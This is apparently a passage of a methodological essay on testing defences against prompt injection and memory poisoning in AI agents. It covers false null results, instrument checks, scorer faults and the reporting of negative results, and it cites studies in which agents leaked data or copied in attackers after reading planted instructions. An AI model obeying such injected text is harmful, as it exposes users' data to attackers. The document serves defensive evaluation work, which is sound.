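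That warning is sensible but too broad. The 36 include Claude Opus 4.7 on factual accuracy, where rewording had an estimated effect of −0.030 and the 95% interval, from −0.056 to −0.006, excludes zero. They also include Qwen 3.6 Flash on relevance, with an estimate of 0.002 and an interval from −0.014 to 0.018. That narrow interval around zero is the best evidence in the study that rewording makes hardly any difference to a judge. Researchers should choose the smallest effect that matters in advance and compare the minimum detectable effect with that, not with their estimate.

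Bellibatlu and colleagues declared effects below 0.02 too small to matter. Nineteen of the 87 estimates are that small. Only one of them, for Qwen 3.6 Flash on relevance, has its whole 95% interval between −0.02 and 0.02. An equivalence test, which uses 90% intervals, would add only a few more. The other small estimates do not show whether rewording has a meaningful effect.

An earlier version of the study shows that a null result can be premature. Using three judges from one company, it reported that rewording had no meaningful effect on factual accuracy. With judges from eight companies, rewording reduced factual accuracy by an average of 0.057, nearly three times the threshold for a meaningful effect.

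Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they set the threshold of 0.02 after they had the first judge's results. They tested the average effect for each task against it, treating judges from the same company as related. The effect clearly exceeded 0.02 for coherence (0.181) and factual accuracy (0.057), but they could not establish that it did for preference (0.045) or relevance (0.034). A rough recalculation from their standard errors suggests that all four effects would have clearly exceeded a threshold of 0.01, but only the effect for coherence would have clearly exceeded 0.05.

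## Null results caused by a faulty test

A large sample does not help if the attacks never reach the agent. Suppose a mistake in the filter team's test program puts every injected e-mail in a folder that the agent never opens. The team runs 400 attacks without the filter and 400 with it, and none succeeds. The upper bound on each success rate is 0.7%, and the team concludes from an equivalence test that the filter makes no practical difference. The team has followed its registered plan. Correcting for multiple tests would not reveal the mistake, because a correction only guards against differences that arise by chance.

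The filter's falsification criterion would expose this fault, because the test is invalid if attacks succeed in fewer than 20% of cases without the filter. It would not expose a fault that affects only the runs with the filter. If the filter crashes on the long documents used in the attacks but not on ordinary ones, attack success falls to zero and usefulness stays the same. The claim then counts as supported under the criterion, although the filter has detected nothing.

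An attack counts as successful only if the agent receives the injected text, acts on it, and the scoring program detects the result. A fault at any of these points can produce a low attack success rate. Evaluators therefore need instrument checks, which test whether the evaluation measures what it is meant to measure. They should register these checks with the hypotheses and review them before the attack results.

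### Attacks that never reach the agent

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt injection benchmark with 43 attack cases. The benchmark's program planted the injected text only if a field describing the location matched one of four exact phrases. In 39 cases the wording differed, so the program planted nothing, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack.

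Attacks that never reach the system being tested usually lower the measured success rate. If only 4 of 43 attacks arrive, a filter that lowers attack success from 30% to 18% appears to lower it from 2.8% to 1.7%. Detecting the real drop takes about 195 attempts each with and without the filter, while detecting the smaller apparent drop takes about 2,750 each.

In the audited benchmark, however, a second fault had raised the attack success rate. The scorer counted a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. The default test content also contained one crude attack, which the benchmark repeated in dozens of runs. The reported rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was 62.8%. Shaw rebuilt the tests so that every attack was in place and the scorer checked the tool's arguments. The model then read the injected text in 41 of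 43 cases and never followed it. This null result is informative because the agent read the attacks, but Shaw limits the finding to these fixed and fairly subtle attacks.

Leong's study of attacks on agent memory contains a more typical false null. In these attacks, the agent saves an instruction from a document planted in a document store. Leong first screened 21 commercial models with ten runs each, and none of the 210 runs leaked anything, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the leak rate. But the store contained no malicious document. In later runs with the document loaded, three Gemini models that had seemed resistant sent data to the attacker in 1, 5 and 10 out of 10 runs.

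Before those later runs, Leong had also fixed a programming error that made the agent's memory keep a label but lose the instruction. The empty store is enough to explain the null result for one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, because it had leaked data in 38 of 40 runs with the document loaded and the error still present. The error mattered more for GPT-5.1, which leaked data in 10 of 10 runs with the error fixed and in none of 10 when Leong put the error back into the same program.

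The error also reversed a conclusion in an experiment on two OpenAI models that was separate from the 108 comparisons described earlier. An earlier version of the paper reported that removing the agent's recall tool raised attack success, because the undefended rates were measured at 0% and 0.9%. With the memory working, both undefended rates were 100%, so removing the tool lowered attack success. Leong collected the defended and undefended runs months apart, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

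### Agents that take no action

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) used 400 cases from Agent Security Bench to examine what agents did when a defence appeared to stop an attack. Two of their defences change the prompt. One wraps a warning around the user's task, and the other marks off the task with delimiters.

| Agent and defence | Attack success, without and with | Cases with at least one tool call | Attack success in those cases |
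|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, warning | 31%, 5% | 94.6%, 40.8% | 32.8%, 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 20%, 12% | 80.8%, 44.2% | 24.5%, 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 10%, 28% | 50.2%, 82.5% | 19.4%, 33.6% |

On Mistral-Nemo, 110 attacks succeeded without the warning and failed with it. In 76 of these, the defended agent called no tool. It wrote out a plan instead of acting, and the benchmark recorded a failed attack. Inaction alone would have lowered attack success from 31% to about 13%. Attacks also succeeded less often when the agent did act, so the warning may have had some protective effect, although the cases in which a defended agent still acts may be unusual. On Qwen3.5-9B, the delimiters made the agent less active but no safer when it acted.

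A drop in ordinary task success often reveals that a model has become less active. Llama-3.1-8B completed 50.5% of its tasks without the warning and 17.0% with it. But Mistral-Nemo completed only 2.3% of its tasks in both conditions, so evaluators could not tell from task success that it had become less active. Evaluators also need to report the action rate.

A test can produce a null result because the model never receives the request. Bounite and Iklassov mistakenly launched four runs with a message format that two of the models do not accept. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. On Mistral-Nemo, a milder version of this fault hid the harmful effect of using delimiters as a defence. The delimiters caused up to 71 of 400 requests to fail, and the benchmark reported 30.0% attack success with them and 30.5% without. In the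 320 cases that reached the model every time, the delimiters raised attack success from 30.3% to 35.6%.

A task can also give the agent no occasion to do what the attacker wants. In Leong's corrected runs, three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5) leaked nothing in 40 runs each. The user had asked only for a draft e-mail and supplied no content for it, and the models sent just one e-mail in the 120 runs. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message, the models copied in the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively. The earlier zeros were therefore not evidence of resistance. Leong designed this follow-up after seeing the zeros, and it changed both the content and the request, so it cannot show which of the two mattered.

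### Measures that cannot detect the effect

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, registered an experiment on agents that collect trade records from an unreliable data service. It was not a security study, but a security team could make the same mistake. The researchers predicted that a steadily worsening service would harm agents more than one with constant trouble of the same average severity. They planned to have each agent do the whole job, including removing duplicates and rows of totals, and to grade its submission with the benchmark's scorer.

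The experiment measured something narrower, the share of records that the agent had fetched. The program removed duplicates and totals before calculating this share, so adding more duplicates or totals could not change it. An agent could change its score only by skipping a faulty page instead of retrying, and no agent did so in 120 episodes. The estimated effect was 0.000 for all three models, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.007. This result would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 and so counted as evidence of no effect. The calculated power to detect a large effect was 99.8%, but the simulation used to calculate it altered the scores directly, which assumes that a real effect would change them.

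Zhang and colleagues disclosed the substitution and repeated the experiment as registered. Two models showed no significant effect. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower with the worsening service (interval 0.002 to 0.023, p = 0.034). Under their registered rule, an effect on one frontier reasoning model was enough to confirm the hypothesis. (This is an "at least one" claim, and correcting for even two models would raise the p-value to 0.068.)

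The effect disappeared when the researchers compared the same submissions with the true records. The registered scorer graded the format of a submission and the agent's own account of its work, rather than the accuracy of the records. It gave invented records 0.987, the same as correct ones, and an empty submission 0.648. The researchers had returned to this scorer to follow their plan, replacing a measure that could not detect an effect.

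Language models used as graders can have a similar fault. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) describes eight models that graded the same 900 responses to jailbreak attempts as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. One grader, Llama 3.1 8B, never chose compliance, which would make the tested model look perfectly safe. Its labels still matched the reference grader's on 78.0% of the responses. The reference grader had labelled 71.6% of them refusals, so always answering "refusal" would have matched almost as often. Counting how often a grader used each label, from the labels it has already assigned, exposes the fault.

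The reference grader may also have missed many successful attacks. Human annotators judged 28.2% of responses compliant, compared with 14.9% for the reference grader on the same items. The human estimate is rough because weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 33 responses, but the gap was similar on a second set of responses (27.1% and 16.5%).

### Checks to register

The faults above lead to six checks. The thresholds are invented and apply to the filter, the banking suite and the first model.

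| Check | What the team registers | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of delivery | The log shows the injected text in the tool's output in at least 390 of 400 cases, with and without the filter | Missing or misplaced attacks |
| Positive control | Attacks succeed in at least 20% of cases without the filter, and again with the filter running but set to allow everything | Attacks that cannot work, or a filter that breaks the test |
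| Negative control | The scorer reports at most 2 successful attacks in 400 runs without injected text | Ordinary behaviour counted as an attack |
| Action rate | The agent calls a tool in at least 90% of cases without the filter; the team also reports the rate with it | Inactive agents and rejected requests |
| Ordinary task success | The agent completes at least 70% of 800 tasks without the filter | An agent too weak to carry out an attack |
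| Scorer check | People who do not know which runs had the filter agree with the scorer on at least 98 of 100 reported successes and 98 of 100 reported failures | A scorer that misses or invents successes |

To prove delivery, the team has to look for the injected text before the filter handles it. A good filter removes the text, so if the team checked what reaches the model instead, it would count every successful defence as invalid. The team can detect some faults before any run. Shaw's program will not start if an attack's location does not exist, if the attacker's goal needs a tool that the agent lacks, or if the user's task would never lead the agent to the infected document.

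Zhang and colleagues recommend testing simple scripts before any model, such as one that always retries and one that always skips. The filter team could write one script that obeys every injected instruction and another that ignores them all. If the first does not score 100% and the second 0%, the fault is in the test program or the scripts, because no model was involved.

*SecureClaw* (2026) shows the value of a positive control. It reports no successes in 2,000 attacks on each of five defended models. Without the defence, attacks on three of those models succeeded 49.8%, 64.6% and 85.4% of the time, so weak attacks cannot explain the zeros for those three. If a model resists every attack a team has even without a defence, the team can run the same cases on a model known to be vulnerable, as Leong did with GPT-5.1. If attacks succeed there, the test program works and the low rate on the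 stronger model is informative, but the team still cannot learn whether the defence helps the stronger model.

A negative control is useful only if it could trigger a false alarm. The scorer reported no successes in Leong's 2,520 runs without an attack, but those runs contained neither the attacker's address nor the sensitive document, so a false alarm was hardly possible. The scorer that Shaw audited reported 21.7% attack success on runs where the correct figure was 1.2%, so it would probably have failed a negative control with ordinary tasks.

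The team should also compare undefended runs with each other. Bounite and Iklassov found that two such runs could differ by 5 points when only a random seed in the software changed, because the seed affected the order in which the agent saw its tools. Listing the tools in alphabetical rather than reverse alphabetical order raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 29.5% to 48.2%, because the benchmark's naming style put the attacker's tools first. If the order differs between the runs with and without a defence, its effect may be mistaken for an effect of the defence.

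Logs should also record failed attempts. No attack succeeded against Yin's agent when it used the hardened prompt, but the agent proposed the harmful tool call in 23% of attack runs, mostly with empty arguments. A small change in the attack or the scoring rule might turn some of those attempts into successes.

To check the scorer, people need to read reported failures as well as reported successes. If 5% of reported failures are really successes, a random sample of 100 reported failures has a 99% chance of containing at least one of these errors.

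### When a check fails

If an instrument check fails, the verdict is "test invalid", and the claim is neither supported nor refuted. More attempts can settle an inconclusive result but cannot fix an invalid test. A test's invalidity is not evidence that its result was wrong. One of Leong's defence tests produced no leaks in 46 runs, but the document store turned out to be empty. With the document loaded, 40 new runs also produced no leaks.

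A low action rate does not always invalidate a test. Shaw gave each model ten trivial tool tasks, and one model failed all ten. Shaw calls that model's security "unmeasurable rather than secure", because it could not have carried out an attack. But if an agent works normally without the filter and stops acting with it, the test is valid and has shown that the filter makes the agent less useful. The team then applies its usefulness limit, which may well refute the claim. Bounite and Iklassov make the same distinction, treating crashes and rejected requests as inconclusive but counting a run in which the agent chose no tool as a failed attack.

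When only some cases are invalid, the team can calculate how much they could change the attack success rate. In one of the delimiter runs on Mistral-Nemo, 120 attacks succeeded in 329 valid cases, and another 71 cases were invalid. The success rate over all 400 cases therefore lies between 30.0%, if every attack in the invalid cases would have failed, and 47.8%, if every one would have succeeded.

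The plan also has to state what the team will do if a check fails. In the experiment on the recall tool, Leong registered a rule to replace any model on which fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The success rate was below 10% on both models, but Leong kept them. Replacing them would not have helped, because the fault was in the memory program. A better rule would have required the team to stop and find the cause before running any defence.

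Researchers can also use the verdict "test invalid" to discard unwelcome results. Registered thresholds limit this if the team applies them to welcome results too, since people tend to look harder for faults when a defence fails than when it appears to work. The team should also publish the invalid runs and fix in advance how many times it may repair and repeat the test. It is safest to run the checks in a pilot that gives no estimate of the defence's effect, as Chen and colleagues did with their signed lists.

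## How to report negative results

A team that has registered its plan, corrected for multiple tests and passed its instrument checks can still mislead readers by publishing only the results it likes. Publication bias means that positive results are published more often than negative ones. It arises when journals reject papers about negative results or researchers never write them. Selective reporting has the same effect within a single paper.

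### Evidence that negative results go missing

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied papers on training neural networks to solve partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods do. These equations describe things such as the flow of air over a wing. In a random sample of the papers, they found 232 whose abstracts mentioned a positive or negative result. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results.

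Those counts could have an innocent explanation, since researchers tend to pick problems on which they expect to succeed and may discuss failures later in the paper. McGreivy and Hakim therefore looked more closely at 82 papers that compared a network's speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed that the network won, but 60 of those 76 comparisons were unfair, for example because the standard method was computing a far more accurate answer. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, and it beat the network in seven. A security team can make a defence look good in much the same way by testing it against weak attacks.

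McGreivy and Hakim also checked how often authors mention speed when it counts against them. One popular kind of network is known to be slower than standard methods at this job. Of 60 randomly chosen papers that used it, only five compared its speed with a standard method's in the abstract, and only seven did so anywhere in the paper. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method, 61 gave the comparison in the abstract. This contrast exaggerates the bias, because McGreivy and Hakim had selected the 76 papers for containing a speed comparison. Seven in 60 is still low, since anyone considering such a network would want to know that it is slow. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

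Fluid mechanics is very different from prompt injection, and a comparable count for AI security is hard to find. Neither the review by Evertz and colleagues nor the catalogue by Leech and colleagues provides one. Researchers could easily repeat the count using abstracts of papers on defences. Comparing registered plans with the resulting papers would be more informative, once enough security teams have registered plans.

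### Accepting a study before its results exist

In a registered report, reviewers decide whether to accept a study before anyone knows how it will turn out. Software security has used the format since 2022 for research on fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing research resembles research on AI defences, because many papers propose a new tool and compare it with older ones on shared benchmarks. Cadar, Böhme and colleagues, in *Journal Special Issue on Fuzzing*, argued that the field's incentives were broken and proposed pre-registration as the remedy. They then organised a workshop, FUZZING, and described its procedure in the Internet Society's *Proceedings of FUZZING 2022* (2022):

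1. Authors submit a draft that sets out their idea and exactly how they will test it.
2. Reviewers judge whether the idea matters and whether the method can test it. They may not count the strength of any preliminary results.
3. Authors present the accepted draft at the workshop and revise it. The journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM) then accepts it in principle.
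4. Authors run the experiments.
5. Reviewers check that the authors followed the protocol, explained any deviations and interpreted the results properly. If so, the journal publishes the article, whatever the results.

Reviewers for the International Fuzzing Workshop accepted seven of the nine submissions in 2022. The workshop still uses registered reports, and the *FUZZING'26* programme lists eight.

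At least two of the seven studies from 2022 became TOSEM articles the following year, and both had disappointing results. Fuzzers usually keep an input if it reaches a new branch of the program. In *Fine-Grained Coverage-Based Fuzzing*, Wu, Nongpoh and colleagues (2023) tried two finer measures of what an input has reached, running two fuzzers on 12 programs for a total of two and a half years of processor time. The finer measures mostly made no difference or made the fuzzers worse, and in their abstract Wu and colleagues advise against using them in general.

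In *DatAFLow*, Herrera, Payer and Hosking (2023) built a fuzzer that tracks data through a program instead of following its branches. Tracking the data made the run-time overhead about ten times higher, and existing fuzzers generally outperformed it, although it found some bugs that they missed. The abstract reports both the weaker overall performance and the extra bugs, and concludes that the popularity of the older approach is "well-founded".

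Two articles show that a study can fail and still complete the whole procedure and be published in a journal. They cannot show that the procedure made either team more candid, because both teams might have published these results anyway.

Negative results can still go unpublished after a study is accepted. The acceptance lapses if authors let the final deadline pass without an extension. In 2026, authors could also choose whether to include their draft in the workshop's proceedings. If they left it out and then abandoned the study, readers would not know that a study was missing.

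Security teams may worry that their models will be obsolete before the reviewers finish. The first stage is fairly quick. The *Call for Papers* from NDSS, the security conference that hosts the workshop, set a deadline of 11 December 2025 and a notification date of 16 January 2026. The journal stage and the experiments take additional time. But a plan can give a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one, as Thomas and colleagues proposed for confirmatory runs.

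### Results from psychology and medicine

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Even if every one of those hypotheses in the ordinary papers had been true, the studies would have needed about 96% power to produce that many positive results.

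Nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. More than half of the registered reports were also replications, some of which probably began with doubts about the original finding. But only about half of the registered reports that tested something new had positive results.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers began to declare their main outcome there in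 advance.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed over the same period. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new drugs less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising drugs first. A registry commits researchers to an outcome but, unlike a registered report, does not guarantee publication. Large, publicly funded trials would probably have been published with or without a registry. If registration did cause part of the drop, it was probably by stopping researchers from switching to whichever outcome looked best.

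### What a results table should contain

Suppose the team with two defences has finished its primary tests, which use the disguised instruction and 400 cases in each setting. It applies the filter's falsification criterion to both defences, with the same 10-point threshold and 20% minimum for attacks without a defence. It adjusts the p-values with Holm's procedure, so readers can compare them directly with 0.05.

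| Defence, suite and model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Drop in points (95% interval) | p-value | Adjusted p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, banking, first model | 120 and 48 of 400 | 18.0 (12.5 to 23.5) | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Supported |
| Filter, banking, second model | 140 and 98 of 400 | 10.5 (4.2 to 16.8) | 0.0012 | 0.008 | Inconclusive |
| Filter, e-mail, first model | 100 and 92 of 400 | 2.0 (−3.9 to 7.9) | 0.51 | 1 | Refuted |
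| Filter, e-mail, second model | 32 and 8 of 400 | 6.0 (3.0 to 9.0) | Below 0.001 | None | Test invalid |
| Prompt, banking, first model | 120 and 88 of 400 | 8.0 (1.9 to 14.1) | 0.010 | 0.059 | Inconclusive |
| Prompt, banking, second model | 140 and 120 of 400 | 5.0 (−1.5 to 11.5) | 0.13 | 0.52 | Inconclusive |
| Prompt, e-mail, first model | 100 of 400 and 128 of 388 | −8.0 (−14.3 to −1.7) | 0.013 | 0.067 | Refuted |
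| Prompt, e-mail, second model | 32 and 30 of 400 | 0.5 (−3.2 to 4.2) | 0.79 | None | Test invalid |

The team would report usefulness in a second table of the same form. For brevity, we assume that both defences stayed within the usefulness limit everywhere.

Readers need the intervals as well as the p-values. In the banking tests on the second model, the filter almost certainly has some effect, since its adjusted p-value is 0.008, but the true drop could be as small as 4 points. The result would look like a success if the team reported only the p-value. The intervals also show a difference between two of the null results. The filter's interval in the e-mail tests on the first model rules out a drop of 10 points, but the prompt's interval in the banking tests on the second model does not.

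The e-mail test on the second model is invalid under the registered rule. Successful attacks fell from 32 to 8 with the filter, but the team cannot claim that it stopped three-quarters of them. The two invalid tests stay in the family of eight with their p-values set to 1, because dropping them would make the correction less strict for the other six.

The rewritten prompt may have helped attackers in e-mail on the first model. That result is not significant after correction, but the team should repeat the comparison with fresh runs before anyone installs the prompt.

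The results table leaves out other information that readers need. The team could add it in a short list like this one:

| Item | What the team prints |
|---|---|
| Runs | 4,800 planned, 4,788 valid |
| Failed runs and exclusions | 12 lost connections, all with the prompt in e-mail on the first model; attack success there lies between 32% and 35%, whatever the missing runs would have shown |
| Discarded work | A pilot of 100 runs on separate tasks, and 400 runs in which the injected e-mails went to the wrong folder |
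| Deviations | One impossible banking case replaced before the first run, with the date and a link to the amendment log |
| Secondary tests | All 16 comparisons under the other two attack conditions, in a table of the same form |
| Exploratory results | 12 groups of e-mail cases examined on the first model; the filter seemed to work in one of them, long e-mails (uncorrected p = 0.01) |

Even a complete table helps only those who read it, and many people read just the abstract. From these results the team could truthfully write, "Our filter cut attack success from 30% to 12% on banking tasks (p < 0.001)." Nobody would guess from that sentence that there were seven other tests. A fair abstract takes a few more lines:

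"We registered eight predictions that a defence would lower attack success by at least 10 percentage points. One was supported, two were refuted, three were inconclusive and two could not be tested. On one model, the filter met the criterion in banking but failed it in e-mail. The rewritten prompt did not meet it in any setting and may have helped attackers in e-mail."

### Keeping score of predictions

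A prediction ledger lists every registered prediction with its verdict. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, print a good example, although their study is not about security. They trained small language models that learned a grammar rule and then lost it as training continued. Given the words "Sue cried because", a model would first continue with "she" and later with "he". Li and Sreedhar predicted when this would happen and whether they could cause or reverse it by editing the training text. Some entries from their ledger, in simpler words, show the format:

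| Registered prediction | Verdict | Reason or note |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing all the evidence for the rule destroys it | Passed | It did so in all three runs |
| Adding evidence back restores the rule | Failed | No run recovered |
| A small public model loses the rule to a stated depth | Failed | It missed by 0.008 |
| Reversing 64.5% of the evidence destroys the rule | Unscoreable | The edit also damaged unrelated skills |
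| A control test for a second rule breaks down under the strongest edit | Failed | The control kept working |

The full ledger has 42 entries, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. Li and Sreedhar had also registered seven falsification criteria, and the results met two of them.

They applied their rules strictly. The prediction about reversing 64.5% of the evidence would otherwise have passed, but the edit failed a check they had registered for damage to other skills. The control test kept working, which made the other results easier to interpret, but they had predicted the opposite, so they counted that prediction as a failure.

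The ledger is in an appendix, and the abstract gives no tally. The abstract does report one of the study's main findings, that adding evidence back did not restore the rule, but it omits that Li and Sreedhar had predicted it would. The finding is still interesting, but a surprise deserves more caution than a confirmed prediction, and Li and Sreedhar could have used one sentence of the abstract to say that this result was unexpected.

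Authors could use the "unscoreable" verdict to hide failures, just as they could use "test invalid", so they should print the number of unscoreable predictions next to the number of passes. They should also keep it separate from "inconclusive". The filter team had six valid tests, with one success and three inconclusive results. Counting those three as unscoreable would raise its success rate from one in six to one in three. Li and Sreedhar's ledger has no inconclusive verdict, so a prediction that narrowly misses its threshold fails. Either system is fine if the authors choose it before the experiment.

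### Testing an unplanned finding once

An honest report also includes findings that nobody predicted, such as the filter's apparent success with long e-mails. But the team looked at 12 groups, so one small p-value could easily be due to chance.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a strict rule for such cases. It studied small language models that write code. When a program fails its tests, a user can show it to the model and ask for a correction, or discard it and ask again from scratch. The study compared these and other approaches on 290 model-task pairs in which eight earlier attempts had failed.

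An earlier registered study in the same series had confirmed one main prediction and found the opposite of another. Two comparisons outside its plan looked better. Asking again from scratch solved a net 18 more cases than showing the failed program (p = 0.0025). Showing the program with details of the tests it had failed also solved 18 more than showing the program alone (p = 0.0020). İşcan discloses inspecting five of the ten possible comparisons.

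İşcan treated both findings as leads and allowed each only one retest, in a new registered family. The new study analyzed only new model outputs. İşcan also decided in advance that a non-significant result in the same direction would count as "failed to confirm", not "refuted", because the study had only 16% to 38% power to detect effects half as large.

Both findings held, again with a net difference of 18 cases. Asking from the beginning solved 25 cases that showing the failed program did not, and the reverse happened seven times (adjusted p = 0.0021). With the details of the failed tests, the split was 21 to 3 (adjusted p = 0.0004). İşcan reports these counts alongside the raw and adjusted p-values and the intervals, so readers can check the statistical tests.

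However, the new study reused the same 290 cases, so it could not rule out luck in the choice of cases. İşcan acknowledges this and also tried 60 other cases. A third registered comparison tested whether details of the failed tests help more than generic text of the same shape, and its result reversed on those 60 cases. Sixty cases are too few to overturn the main result, but the reversal is a reason to test on new tasks.

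The limit of one attempt matters because retesting is easy. If the filter has no effect on long e-mails and each new test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, a team that runs 20 tests has a 40% chance of at least one false confirmation. The team should register one test on long e-mails written for that test, choose a sample large enough to detect a useful effect, and report the outcome either way.

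### Reasons for withholding results

Reviewers often prefer papers about things that work, with some reason. A defence can fail because the idea is bad, but it can also fail because the researchers built it carelessly or tested too few attacks. A negative result is useful only if they can rule out the last two explanations, for example with a positive control and an interval narrow enough to exclude any drop that would matter. The fuzzing workshop asks that papers reporting negative results analyse why the idea failed, and argues that publishing them saves other teams from repeating the work.

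Some failed ideas don't warrant a paper of their own. A team that tries 30 prompts in an afternoon and publishes the one that worked has little to report about the other 29. But it should include a sentence saying that it tried 30, because readers need that number to judge the result.

Careers and money give people stronger reasons to stay silent. McGreivy and Hakim point out that people who apply machine learning to science depend on the belief that it will be useful there for promotion or a well-paid job. The same is true of people who sell defences. A company that reports where its filter failed may lose customers to a competitor that reports nothing, so appeals to honesty will probably achieve little. Buyers and conferences have more influence because they can require the full table from everyone. Before the first run, an outside evaluator can insist on a contract that lets it publish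 whatever it finds.

Limited evidence suggests that commercial money need not distort results when other safeguards exist. In the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result. But all of those trials also had public funding, so they are weak evidence about a company that tests its own product alone.

The objection specific to security is that publishing a negative result can help attackers. If the filter team reports that its filter misses malicious instructions in e-mail, attackers know to send them that way. If nobody uses the filter, the team can publish at once. If a bank has installed it, the team should warn the bank and the supplier first and publish after a fixed delay. Researchers who find vulnerabilities in ordinary software commonly allow 90 days for a repair.

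The team can also redact the report. It might publish every count, interval and verdict, along with the general type of each attack, but withhold the exact texts that got past the filter. It can publish a hash of the withheld file and let trusted researchers inspect the texts before their public release. Some material may have to stay private permanently, such as a model's instructions for making a weapon, but the team can still publish how often the model produced them. Redaction prevents most readers from checking whether the attacks were realistic or the scoring was right.

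Keeping a weakness secret often protects less than it seems to, because an attacker who keeps rewriting failed attacks, as Yin's did, can often find it without reading about it. Secrecy does the most harm to people who would otherwise have avoided the filter or limited what their agent can do. Delaying publication is also less useful here than in ordinary software, because a supplier can usually repair an ordinary software fault, but there may be no repair for prompt injection.

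A team should write its disclosure rule into the registered plan, including the length of any delay and the kinds of detail it will withhold. The rule should be the same whether a defence works or fails. A team that decides after seeing the results may use security as a reason to withhold those that embarrass it.
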